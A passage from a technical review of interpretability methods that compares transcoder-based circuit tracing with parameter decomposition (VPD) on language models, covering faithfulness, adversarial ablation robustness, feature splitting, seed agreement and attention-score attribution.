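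The sparsity penalty encourages latents to write to many layers. Anthropic's version depends on the length of a latent's decoder vectors joined end to end. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of 16 layers, the joined vector has a length of $\sqrt{16} = 4$, while 16 separate latents that each write one such vector have a total length of 16. Once a latent is active, writing to more layers therefore adds little to the penalty. Adding up the lengths layer by layer would remove this advantage, but in an informal trial on a Qwen 3 model, doing so made little difference to how the active latents were distributed across layers. Another possible remedy is to let each latent write only to the next few layers. Training would also take less compute, but some of the short paths that make CLT graphs readable would be lost.

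It is harder to establish that CLTs skip steps in real language models, because nobody knows the correct circuit. The evidence so far consists of cases where PLTs and CLTs lead to different conclusions about the same behaviour. In one, Gemma 2 2B continues the text of a common software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". The PLT graph included latents that respond to lists of present-tense verbs in all kinds of text, along with latents for "sell" and related words. The CLT graph had no counterpart to the verb latents and ran mostly from the first two layers to the output, as if the model had memorised the licence.

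Inhibiting the verb latents made the model predict "selling" in the real licence. In an invented licence, it shifted the model's predictions towards participles such as "publishing" and "printing". This suggests that the model uses a general mechanism for verbs here and that the CLT left it out. The evidence isn't conclusive, because intervening on a direction can change a model's output even if that direction isn't part of the model's usual computation.

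### Circuit tracing on a known mechanism

Researchers can also test faithfulness by tracing a circuit they already understand by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this for the year-comparison task in GPT-2 small. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had partly worked out how the model does this task, finding MLP neurons that lower the scores of years before the start year and raise the scores of later ones.

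Goodfire trained a CLT on 100 million tokens of web text and made an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely outputs, the researchers selected the 16 most influential latents. They then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different start years and calculated how much each latent raised or lowered the score of every two-digit answer. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had used the same analysis on neurons, so the two sets of results could be compared.

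The CLT found relevant latents without the laborious experiments of the 2023 work, but the latents divided up the task differently from the neurons. The most influential latent for the answer "18" promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the start year. For example, it would promote 62 even when the start year was 1790. Other latents were very narrow. One contributed only when the start year ended in 11, and another only when it ended in 06 to 14. A fairly influential latent promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. The latent that promotes even numbers after odd ones also activated on the "and" in "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general.

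Goodfire says the narrowest latents look more like special-case lookups than the neurons do. One would expect this if the CLT had replaced a general comparison with memorised cases. But the researchers chose all the latents from a single prompt about 1711, and averaging over many prompts might have selected a cleaner set. They also measured each latent in isolation, with a technique designed for transformers, although CLT latents act together and write to several layers. For some latents, the passages that activated them most strongly didn't match their measured effects on the task, and Goodfire couldn't explain why. The replication is therefore good evidence that CLTs find parts relevant to a task, but much weaker evidence about whether those parts work together as GPT-2's own parts do.

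### What error nodes and interventions can settle

One reply from defenders of circuit tracing is that error nodes record how much of the target's computation the transcoder missed. This is an advantage when the transcoder has no latent for something. But an error node measures the difference between two outputs, so it can't detect a correct output reached in the wrong way. On Olah's repeated point, the error would be close to zero. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a CLT with no error on its training data could still have learned a fundamentally different function, which would become apparent only on unfamiliar inputs. They hope that varied training data and the need to match every layer's activations make this less likely.

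The stronger reply is that researchers test the graphs on the target model. For example, swapping "Texas" latents for "California" ones makes Claude answer "Sacramento", as the substitute model predicted.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model as a whole by making the same changes to it and to the target model, then comparing the effects on later activations. One layer later, the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. The direction of the effects was more accurate than their size, which could become very inaccurate. They suspect that normalisation is responsible, because the local replacement model holds it fixed while the target model adjusts it after a change.

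Larger CLTs reconstruct activations more accurately, but they did no better on this test and in some respects did worse. Lower reconstruction error is therefore not good evidence of greater faithfulness.

The tests in individual case studies are also fairly lenient. Researchers usually change a group of latents at once and check only whether the effects go in the expected direction. They also try the change at several layers and use the one where it has the largest effect. Such a test can confirm that a group of latents has roughly the role shown in the graph, but the graph's much more detailed predictions, about every edge between individual latents, remain mostly untested.

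### What an exact sum leaves open

Parameter decomposition doesn't need a substitute, but the fact that its parts sum exactly to the network's weights is weak evidence that its explanation is right. VPD's remainder makes the sum exact whatever the subcomponents are, so even random rank-one matrices would meet this requirement. Keeping the remainder small is a stricter requirement, but subcomponents that cancel each other can still form a shortcut the target network never uses, as Christensen and Smith found in GPT-2. The case for the method therefore depends on the ablation tests, which rely on a separate network to predict which subcomponents are necessary.

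The dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues list imply that this network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the target model. Unlike the target, it can also use tokens that come later in the text. A decomposition that relies on such a predictor isn't a self-contained account of the computation. A researcher has to run the target model on a new text and pass the activations to the predictor, which nobody has explained, to find out which subcomponents the text needs.

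The danger is that the predictor performs computation that the subcomponents should perform, as with the lookup table, where all the computation is in choosing the right entry. VPD's any-combination rule makes it much harder to succeed by clever selection alone.

The ablations also test some of the predictor's mistakes better than others. If it gives a necessary subcomponent an importance of 0, removing that subcomponent changes the output, and training can correct the mistake. If it gives an unnecessary subcomponent an importance of 1, the mask stays at 1, so no ablation tests whether the subcomponent was needed. Only the training penalty on total importance discourages this mistake. The ablations therefore give better evidence that a subcomponent is irrelevant to a text than that it is essential.

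Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the current predictor treats importance as largely all-or-nothing, although subcomponents affect the output to varying degrees. They suggest a predictor that ranks subcomponents, so that a researcher could choose between a short, rough explanation and a longer, more accurate one.

If a network had one correct set of mechanisms and VPD reliably found it, runs with different random seeds should produce the same subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent in one run with the most similar one in another and found an average cosine similarity of 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained subcomponents. The runs therefore agree far more than chance but are far from identical. The researchers respond that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, which is plausible, since even an identity matrix can be split into perpendicular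 pieces in infinitely many ways. If so, an individual subcomponent may reflect only one of several valid ways to divide up a mechanism, and conclusions about it may not carry over to another run.

### How much robustness is enough?

The most serious evidence against VPD comes from its authors' own tests. They gave an adversary increasing numbers of steps to find harmful ablations of supposedly unimportant parts, and measured the KL divergence from the target model's predictions:

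| Optimisation steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most $\ln 50{,}277 \approx 10.8$. After 160 steps, the ablated model is therefore much worse than random guessing, because it gives almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the target. After 20 steps, its text still makes some sense.

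Bushnaq and colleagues reply that a decomposition shouldn't have to survive every possible attack. Their example is the noise from unused circuits in superposition, which mostly cancels out unless an adversary chooses which circuits to remove. If $N$ such circuits each change a token's score by $\varepsilon$, upward or downward at random, the typical total change is $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$. If an adversary removes the circuits that lower the score, the rest raise it by about $\varepsilon N / 2$. For 10,000 circuits and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the adversary increases the change from about 0.1 to about 5.

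An explanation that had to include nearly all 10,000 circuits would no longer be short. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that the circuits a shorter explanation omits have some influence, so it is only mostly faithful. They think omitting them is usually worthwhile, because their influence matters only when someone removes a very particular set of circuits on a particular input.

The argument is sound and resembles Olah's reason for not wanting a transcoder to match the Jacobian perfectly. According to both, superposition creates small effects that a good explanation should ignore.

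It probably doesn't account for the figures in the table, however. The adversary in this test had to use the same ablations on all 128 texts in the batch, to stop it from exploiting the noise on any one of them. If the direction of each circuit's noise in the example above varied independently between texts, the best single set of removals for 128 texts would raise the score by only about 0.35 on average, instead of 5. This estimate is rough, because an adversary can attack different tokens on different texts, and later layers can amplify small errors. Still, a divergence of 25 across a whole batch looks more like a systematic flaw in the decomposition than like harmless noise.

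Bushnaq and colleagues list poor robustness among the method's limitations and don't claim that noise explains the result. They suspect that much better results are possible. One of their ideas is to focus the search on combinations of subcomponents that are important on other texts in the batch, which is where combining two explanations would fail.

They admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. As a practical standard, they propose that a decomposition should withstand the ablations someone might realistically make to understand or edit the model, on the inputs that person cares about. By this standard, the results at 20 optimiser steps may matter more than those at 320, because a researcher who deletes a few subcomponents related to biology is unlikely to choose a combination that takes an optimiser hundreds of steps to find.

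The standard is less reassuring when an optimiser chooses the edit. Someone who trained masks to remove an unwanted behaviour would search the same ablations as the adversary, and might find the same weak points by accident. It would help to measure realistic cases directly, for example by combining the important subcomponents for the two texts in a pair, and checking over many pairs how often the combination still gives the right output on both texts.

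### Short weights and short computations

Even a fully robust decomposition would leave part of the computation unexplained. VPD looks for a short description of the weights that matter on an input, but the field's goal is a short description of what the network does with those weights. Bushnaq and colleagues call the first description a proxy for the second, and say they have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

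A list of active subcomponents can miss how they interact at the nonlinearities. Suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(s - 1.5)$, where $s is the sum of the subcomponents' contributions, and two subcomponents each contribute 1 when active. Either one alone leaves the neuron at 0, but together they bring it to 0.5, so the neuron activates only when both are active. The list would include both rank-one matrices but wouldn't show this interaction. A single subcomponent in the first MLP matrix can write to all 3,072 neurons of a layer, and its effect on each neuron depends on the other subcomponents.

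Transcoders replace the neurons, so the influence of one latent on another becomes a simple product. VPD keeps the real neurons, so researchers still have to explain how its subcomponents interact through them. Early measurements by Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that these interactions are simpler than they could have been, but the researchers consider this evidence far from conclusive. A complete explanation would be an algorithm that someone could run to calculate the model's output. For now, Bushnaq and colleagues also draw attribution graphs, which can't be used this way.

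### Other routes

Some researchers doubt that either decomposition is necessary. Neurons are already parts of the network, so a circuit made of neurons needs neither a substitute nor a predictor of importance. Ameisen and colleagues say their graph-building method also works with neurons and can yield useful insights, although transcoders did better on all their measures. Arora and colleagues have since found that neuron circuits can be much smaller than earlier comparisons suggested, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that argument. However, a neuron may have several unrelated functions, so a correct list of neurons can still be hard to understand.

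Others would rather build networks that are easier to explain in the first place. In a weight-sparse model, training forces most of the weights to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others and researchers can read circuits from the connections that remain. Tensor-based architectures replace the usual nonlinear function with multiplication. A bilinear layer, for instance, multiplies the results of two matrices entry by entry:

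$$y_k = \Big(\sum_i A_{ki}\, x_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j B_{kj}\, x_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} A_{ki} B_{kj}\, x_i x_j$$

The numbers $A_{ki}B_{kj}$ form a three-dimensional array, or tensor, that describes the layer exactly on every input. Researchers can analyse it without asking which neurons are active. With either design, they explain the model that actually runs, so they don't have to check whether a substitute is faithful to it. But they can't use these approaches to explain existing models, and developers would have to accept any loss of performance or increase in training compute from a more transparent design.

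## The two methods measured on the same small model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained PLTs and CLTs on the same four-layer model that they had decomposed with VPD. They replaced all four MLP layers at once with each method's sparse version and measured how much the cross-entropy loss rose. A smaller rise for a given number of active parts is better.

The transcoders had about 4,000 or 32,000 latents per layer. They used BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest latent activations across a whole batch. The number of active latents per token position averages a chosen value, $k$, but difficult positions can use more than easy ones. The researchers trained versions with $k$ set to 8, 16, 32 and 64.

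### What counts as one active part

An active latent and an active subcomponent are different kinds of object. In this model, a PLT latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector of 768 entries each, or 1,536 numbers in total. A CLT latent in the first layer has one encoder vector and four decoder vectors, one for each layer, or 3,840 numbers, while one in the last layer has 1,536. A VPD subcomponent belongs to a single matrix and has one vector of 768 entries and one of 3,072, or 3,840 numbers. An MLP layer has two matrices, so VPD needs active subcomponents in both to reproduce one layer.

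Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted active parts in three ways. The table applies them to a hypothetical case with 16 active latents in every layer, or 16 active subcomponents in every MLP matrix. The figures are calculated from the model's dimensions and are not experimental results.

| Way of counting | PLT | CLT | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parts per layer (transcoders) or per matrix (VPD) | 16 | 16 | 16 |
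| Active parts behind one MLP layer's output, on average | 16 | 40 | 32 |
| Numbers in all the active parts together | 98,304 | 172,032 | 491,520 |

The CLT's 40 is an average over the layers. 16 latents write to the first MLP output, but 64 write to the last, because latents from all four layers contribute to it. Counting the numbers in the active parts is the least favorable comparison for VPD, which uses five times as many as the PLT in this example.

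These counts leave out the computation done by the neurons. A latent has one simple nonlinear step, whereas a subcomponent in the first MLP matrix can feed 3,072 neurons, where it interacts with other subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues say that fewer parts make a better explanation only if the parts use a similar amount of computational machinery, and it isn't clear that latents and subcomponents do.

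### Results with the usual training

VPD did better than both kinds of transcoder on all three measures. It raised the loss less for a given number of active parts, and also for a given number of values in those parts, so its advantage doesn't depend on which unit is counted.

However, this result may depend on how the researchers trained the transcoders. They used the usual objective, matching the output of each MLP layer, so an error in that output counts equally whether or not it affects the model's prediction. VPD trains on the model's final predictions, which the test also measures. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this is arguably unfair to transcoders, so they ran a second comparison.

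### Training both on the final output

For this comparison, they trained new transcoders to minimise the KL divergence from the target model's predictions, as VPD does. They then had to decide what a transcoder in a later layer should receive as input, given that the transcoders before it make errors. They tried three arrangements:

- **Errors passed on:** each transcoder reads the residual stream with all the earlier errors in it.
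- **Clean inputs:** each transcoder reads the activations that the target model would have had at that layer.
- **One layer at a time:** a transcoder replaces a single MLP layer, and the others stay as they were.

A transcoder that computed exactly what its MLP layer computes would do about equally well in all three. Bushnaq and colleagues tested every set of transcoders in the arrangement it was trained for and in the other two. The table shows the rise in cross-entropy loss for PLTs and VPD:

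| | Test matches training | Test differs from training |
|---|---|---|
| PLTs trained with errors passed on | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 with clean inputs |
| PLTs trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 with errors passed on |
| PLTs trained one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four layers replaced |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 in all three tests | 0.32–0.42 in all three tests |

VPD no longer does better than the transcoders when they are tested under the conditions they were trained for. PLTs trained on clean inputs with $k = 16$ raised the loss by about 0.23 when tested on clean inputs, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. But the same kind of PLT failed badly when its inputs contained errors from earlier PLTs. CLTs showed the same pattern. Across the transcoders trained with all four layers replaced, a mismatch between training and test conditions made the increase in loss 3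 to 20 times larger.

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders learn to compensate for each other's errors. Suppose the first layer's transcoder always writes 0.9 where the real layer writes 1. The second layer's transcoder can learn to add the missing 0.1 to its own output, which makes the final prediction right. The pair then reproduces the combined effect of the two layers, but neither transcoder reproduces its own layer. If only the second transcoder is put into the original model, it will still add the 0.1, and the result will be too high by that amount.

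This is good evidence against training transcoders on the final output, but much weaker evidence against circuit tracing as researchers practise it. They normally train transcoders on the output of each layer, where the transcoders cannot compensate for each other in this way. A joint report by Anthropic and other groups found a milder version of the same problem in GPT-2, where fine-tuning the transcoders on the model's predictions made the attribution graphs slightly less complete.

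Still, the two comparisons together show a tradeoff in training transcoders. Transcoders trained on each layer's output need more active parts to reach the same predictive accuracy, while those trained on the final output no longer individually resemble the layers they replace. On this model, VPD has neither problem to the same degree.

VPD's stability has two possible explanations, and the experiment can't separate them. Bushnaq and colleagues emphasise that a set of subcomponents is part of the original layer, with the original nonlinearities, rather than a different function that gives similar results. They also point out that VPD's training masks a random selection of matrices at every step. VPD was therefore trained on arrangements much like all three tests, while each transcoder was trained on only one. Training transcoders with a random selection of layers replaced would show how much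 of the difference in stability comes from this broader training.

VPD's own figures are also hard to reconcile. When Bushnaq and colleagues masked all 24 matrices and kept only the subcomponents with an importance above 0, the loss rose by 0.23. Replacing only the MLP layers should raise the loss less, and replacing just one of them less still, yet the rise here is 0.32 to 0.42 in every case. The tests may have used different text or settings. The gap between 0.18 and 2.9 is too large for this to matter, but a difference of 0.1 between VPD and a transcoder probably isn't meaningful.

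### Finding the intruder

A short explanation is useful only if people can understand its parts. To test whether they can, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several passages on which a latent or subcomponent is active, plus one "intruder" on which it is not, and asked the language model to pick out the intruder. This is easy if the other passages clearly have something in common. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. They chose intruders with similar activation densities so that the language model couldn't just look for the passage with the fewest active tokens.

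VPD's score depended heavily on which subcomponents counted as active. It improved drastically when Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importances below 0.1. The subcomponents then scored about as well as the latents of transcoders trained the usual way, and better than those of transcoders trained on the final output.

The threshold seems reasonable. Raising the cutoff from 0 to 0.1 barely increases the decomposed model's loss, so the discarded importances contribute very little. BatchTopK transcoders also discard their weakest activations by design. But the average of 205 active subcomponents per position includes every importance above 0, so a reader of an explanation at that level of detail would also see the less coherent activity.

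The test also shows only whether a subcomponent is active in similar contexts, not whether what it writes is related to those contexts. A subcomponent could respond only to the names of months and still write a direction that nobody can interpret.

### More capacity, narrower parts?

A transcoder with more latents may replace a broad latent with several narrow ones. This is called feature splitting, and it can improve both sparsity and accuracy, but in the extreme case a transcoder could have one latent for every passage in its training data and explain nothing.

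SPD had avoided splitting on the toy model with an added identity matrix. To see whether the same holds in a language model, Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, one, two and four times its standard number of subcomponents, or roughly 19,000 to 156,000. Between 6,500 and 7,000 were alive in every run. Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same, so keeping the number down didn't reduce accuracy. The transcoders used nearly all their latents, with both the small and the large dictionaries. The researchers report the same behaviour from parameter decomposition in every other model they have tried, including a two-layer model trained on simple stories.

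"Alive" here means active at least once in every million tokens. The earlier figure of 9,972 for the standard run counted subcomponents with an average importance above one in a million. Because an importance can't meaningfully exceed 1, a subcomponent that meets the earlier criterion should have an importance above 0 at least once per million tokens. The lower count must therefore come from a stricter cutoff for activity or from a narrower set of matrices. This doesn't affect the comparison between runs, but the difference between the two totals isn't evidence that the number of mechanisms changed.

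A growing number of latents doesn't prove splitting, because a larger transcoder might learn features that the smaller one lacked. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compared the output directions of latents across transcoders of different sizes. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. In the small PLT, 57% of the latents had more than one match in the large PLT, which suggests that the large one had split them. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest.

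The 57% is convincing evidence of splitting in transcoders. The 2.7% is weaker evidence that VPD avoids it, because subcomponents from different runs tend not to resemble each other closely, and a subcomponent with no match in the larger run counts as not having split. The steady number of live subcomponents is better evidence that VPD avoids splitting.

Something like splitting has appeared once in parameter decomposition, in SPD's results on the output matrix of the compressed-computation model. In that case, Bushnaq and colleagues had raised the penalty on importance, not the number of subcomponents, and many subcomponents also had small importances for functions other than their own. The main cause was the flaw that let ablation masks become slightly negative, so that SPD could subtract a subcomponent instead of just removing it.

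### Is splitting a fault?

Splitting is arguably just a change of resolution. Suppose a small transcoder has one latent for animals and a large one has separate latents for dogs, birds and fish. If the target model later treats dogs and birds differently, the larger transcoder gives a more informative account. A researcher can use the small transcoder for an overview and the large one to investigate a single strange answer.

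Parts can also be too broad. Cao and colleagues decomposed GPT-2 small with their own method and examined a head that helps the model keep track of names. They found a component for tokens that follow any name, but a more specific signal for the token after "John" would have explained the behaviour better. They suggest that some mechanisms may require a finer decomposition.

This defence works only when the narrow parts correspond to differences in the target model's computation, and with the identity matrix they don't. A transcoder can give dogs and birds separate latents even if the layer handles both with the same operation. A researcher can't tell from the latents alone whether the layer treats them differently, and would have to intervene on the target model to check whether the narrow latents have different effects there.

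VPD doesn't offer a single natural resolution either. How finely it divides a model is set by the strength of the training penalties, not by the number of subcomponents. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, a weak penalty on frequency tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated roles. The 6,500 to 7,000 live subcomponents therefore reflect one choice of penalties. The experiment does show that VPD doesn't divide a model further just because it has room for more subcomponents.

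### Agreement between training runs

The agreement of 0.28 between VPD runs with different random seeds is easier to judge next to the figures for transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues calculated these in the same way, averaging the similarity of each part $a_i$ to the most similar part $b_j$ in another run:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j\ \cos(a_i, b_j)$$

They trained five runs of VPD and five of each kind of transcoder:

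| Parts | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|
| PLT latents, usual training | 0.81 |
| CLT latents, usual training | 0.61 |
| VPD, directions read | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions written | 0.48 |
| PLT latents, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| CLT latents, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD, groups of subcomponents | 0.32 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Untrained directions | 0.13 |

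The 0.28 for whole subcomponents makes VPD look worse than it is. The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their two directions:

$$\cos(u v^\top,\ u' v'^\top) = \cos(u, u')\,\cos(v, v')$$

Two subcomponents whose directions each match at 0.5 therefore score 0.25. Bushnaq and colleagues instead compare the transcoders' scores with the score for VPD's separate directions, which is about 0.5. By that measure, VPD is slightly more consistent than transcoders trained on the final output but far less consistent than transcoders trained the usual way.

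One explanation is that the usual transcoder training leaves less freedom, because a transcoder has to reproduce the activations after every layer, whereas VPD only has to preserve the final output. Bushnaq and colleagues leave a loss on internal activations out of VPD because they think that matching those activations perfectly would also reproduce noise from superposition. When they tried adding one, the error in the activations fell only from 0.41 to 0.33.

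The researchers suggest that a network has many equally good decompositions. In the simplest version of this idea, two runs find the same mechanism but split it into different rank-one pieces. If that were the main reason the runs disagree, agreement should rise sharply when the pieces are grouped back together, but it rises only from 0.28 to 0.32. Different runs may find different mechanisms, though this result isn't decisive because the researchers didn't tune their grouping algorithm carefully.

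Consistency doesn't prove that a method is right, either. In Olah's toy example, a transcoder memorised a point because that point was repeated in the training data. A new random seed wouldn't change the data, so the same false latent could well appear in every run. Ordinary transcoders are therefore more reliable on the seed test, but this doesn't show that the parts they reliably find belong to the target model.

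### How fair was the comparison?

The people who ran these tests also invented VPD, and they had put much more effort into making it work than into the transcoders. They trained all the transcoders with the same learning rate, although the transcoders differed in type, size and sparsity.

The transcoders also trained on far less text. VPD trained for 400,000 steps on batches of 64 sequences with 512 tokens each, or about 13.1 billion tokens. Each transcoder trained on 500 million, about 26 times fewer. Anthropic used about 3 billion tokens to train the CLT for its 18-layer research model. The shortage probably matters most for rare latents. A latent that is active once per million tokens would have been active about 500 times during training, compared with about 13,000 times for an equally rare subcomponent. Longer training might have improved the transcoders substantially or hardly at all,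 and finding out would require a new experiment.

VPD also has a less obvious advantage because it selects its active parts using more information. A transcoder selects its active latents from the residual stream at one layer and one position, whereas VPD's importance predictor receives activations from all layers and positions. This extra information can reduce the number of parts VPD needs, and the counts of active parts don't include the predictor. Adversarial training limits how much VPD can gain this way, but the comparison would be cleaner if the predictor received only the information available to a transcoder.

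Some test conditions put VPD at a disadvantage. The transcoders trained on the final output were optimized for exactly what the matched test measured. VPD was trained with many kinds of masks, but the test used only masks that keep the important subcomponents. Training VPD directly on those masks would have given almost perfect reconstruction.

The target model also affects the comparison. A four-layer model has no long chains of similar latents for a CLT to shorten. A deeper model might favour CLTs more, or it might make errors accumulate more for every method.

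### Tests by other researchers

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the comparison on this model. *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, uses the published decomposition to fine-tune the model. Its author got better results after switching to a single subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. This is mild evidence that the subcomponent corresponds to something real, but the project doesn't compare VPD with transcoders.

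The closest outside test comes from Cao and colleagues, whose framework treats a transcoder as a way of decomposing weights. They applied VPD and a transcoder to one weight matrix in each of three larger models: an MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, another in Gemma-2-2B, and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. In this version, each latent replaces part of a single matrix instead of part of an MLP layer:

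$$\hat{y} = \sum_{c\,:\,v_c \cdot x > 0} u_c\,(v_c \cdot x)$$

The direction $v_c$ determines whether the part is active and how strongly, as in an ordinary transcoder. The parts don't have to add up to the original matrix. All the decompositions were trained on 2 billion tokens, with a target of 32 active parts per position.

Cao and colleagues used the same kind of intruder test, in which 0.20 is chance:

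| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD with an extra loss on the matrix's own output | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Transcoder for one matrix | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Cao and colleagues' own method | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

VPD was clearly better than chance only on the smallest model. On the two larger models, it stayed near chance even with an importance threshold of 0.1, which had made a large difference in the original test.

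Cao and colleagues also tested whether each part's output matches the contexts in which the part is active. They trained a separate SAE on the matrix's output, found the latent that each part affected most, and asked a language model whether the part and the latent had similar meanings. On a scale where random pairs score 0, the transcoder scored 0.94, 0.27 and 0.64 on the three models, while VPD scored 0.31, −0.02 and 0.17.

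These results contradict the finding that subcomponents are about as interpretable as latents, but there is good reason to suspect that VPD was run with poor settings. Cao and colleagues were promoting a competing method. They used the same VPD loss coefficients for all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues had warned that the coefficient on importance usually needs tuning for each new model. Bushnaq and colleagues had also advised against starting with far more subcomponents than necessary. For the GPT-2 matrix, Cao and colleagues started with 24,576, eight times as many as Bushnaq and colleagues had used for a matrix of the same shape.

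The Gemma result looks like a failed training run. Subcomponents on Gemma were often active on the same tokens, with an average overlap between pairs of 0.44, compared with 0.01 on GPT-2. When Cao and colleagues used VPD, they often found its sparsity penalty too weak or too strong. They added an automatic adjustment to the version with the extra loss, and report that giving ordinary VPD the same adjustment doesn't change their conclusions.

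Even if better settings would improve VPD's results, the test suggests that VPD is harder to use than a transcoder on an unfamiliar model. Neither the intruder test nor the comparison of meanings measures whether the transcoder's parts are more faithful to the weights. When Cao and colleagues added VPD's faithfulness losses to the transcoder, its scores generally got worse. Making parts easy to interpret may therefore partly conflict with making them add up to the original weights.

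## Explaining attention

The comparison on the four-layer model covered only the MLP layers, because a transcoder processes each token position separately and so can't replace an attention layer. But on some prompts, the most interesting part of the computation is how attention selects which earlier word to use.

### Where to look and what to carry

Researchers study an attention head as two circuits. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. Leaving out normalisation and a constant factor, the score that head $h$ at position $t$ gives to an earlier position $t'$ is

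$$s^h_{t,t'} = x_t^\top\, W_{QK}^h\, x_{t'}, \qquad W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^\top W_K^h$$

where $x_t$ is the residual stream at position $t$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. With three positions and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what information the head moves. With $A^h_{t,t'}$ for the attention weights, the output of the whole layer is

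$$\text{output}_t = \sum_h \sum_{t' \le t} A^h_{t,t'}\; W_{OV}^h\, x_{t'}, \qquad W_{OV}^h = W_O^h W_V^h$$

If a text has mentioned Harry Potter and the current word is "Harry", the QK circuit of an induction head gives a high weight to the earlier "Potter", and the OV circuit copies it.

The output is a sum over heads, so one behaviour can be spread over several of them. One possible reason is that each head has limited capacity. In the four-layer model, six heads share 768 dimensions, so each can carry only 128 dimensions of information. Several heads have to attend to the same position to move more than that from it.

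Heads can also combine to do something that none of them does alone. Suppose one head attends equally to words A and B, while another attends only to B. If the layer doubles what the first head moves and subtracts what the second moves, only the information from A remains: $2 \times (0.5, 0.5) - (0, 1) = (1, 0)$. Someone who examined the two heads separately would find none that attends only to A.

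In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for such combinations in an 18-layer model. They trained a multi-token transcoder, whose latents move between positions along a learned mixture of the layer's real attention patterns. When they limited each latent to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active latents to reach the same error, and the latents looked less coherent. A more restricted transcoder should do somewhat worse anyway, and they present the work as preliminary, but the size of the difference suggests that many behaviours use several heads.

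### What frozen attention leaves out

Because standard circuit tracing freezes the attention patterns, its graphs don't explain why a head attended where it did. Recent work such as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still freezes them. The graphs also add up the contributions of all heads, so an edge between two positions doesn't show which heads carried the information.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can hide. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which means only that the model said "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally". When Claude answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list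 of options but doesn't explain how the model selected that option.

### Attention scores as sums over pairs of latents

Kamath and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, extended the method to explain the scores. They trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each $x_t$ is a sum of latents' directions $d_i$ with activations $a_i(t)$, plus a bias and an error. Putting this sum into the formula for the score gives

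$$s^h_{t,t'} = \sum_{i,j} \underbrace{a_i(t)\; a_j(t')}_{\text{depends on the input}} \times \underbrace{d_i^\top\, W_{QK}^h\, d_j}_{\text{same for every input}} + \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

Each term belongs to a pair of latents, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. If a "first name" latent has activation 2, a "title before a name" latent has activation 3, and the fixed part is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. Researchers can sort the pairs by the size of their contributions and read the labels of the largest ones.

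They also need to know which heads matter for a given edge. With transcoders this is hard to calculate, because information can pass through any sequence of heads between two distant layers. In a model with 12 heads per layer, it can go through any one of them or skip the layer, so there are $13^{10}$, or about 138 billion, possible routes across ten layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by drawing edges only between SAE latents in adjacent layers. The contribution of head $h$ to an edge from latent $i$ at $t'$ to latent $j$ at $t$ is then

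$$a_i(t')\; a_j(t)\; \big(d_j^\top\, W_{OV}^h\, d_i\big)\; A^h_{t,t'}$$

They call these contributions head loadings. With this solution, MLP layers are no longer linear in the graph, so an edge that passes through one may be valid only for the prompt being analyzed. Kamath and colleagues had also tried adding latents for the attention layers to a transcoder-based graph, but the reconstruction errors accumulated and error nodes came to dominate the graph.

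For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the researchers found a two-step induction mechanism. At the first "Sally", latents for first names interact with latents for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", and the heads involved record that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the important heads give high scores to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" latents on "Sally", only where these heads compute their scores, the model began to predict generic aunt names.

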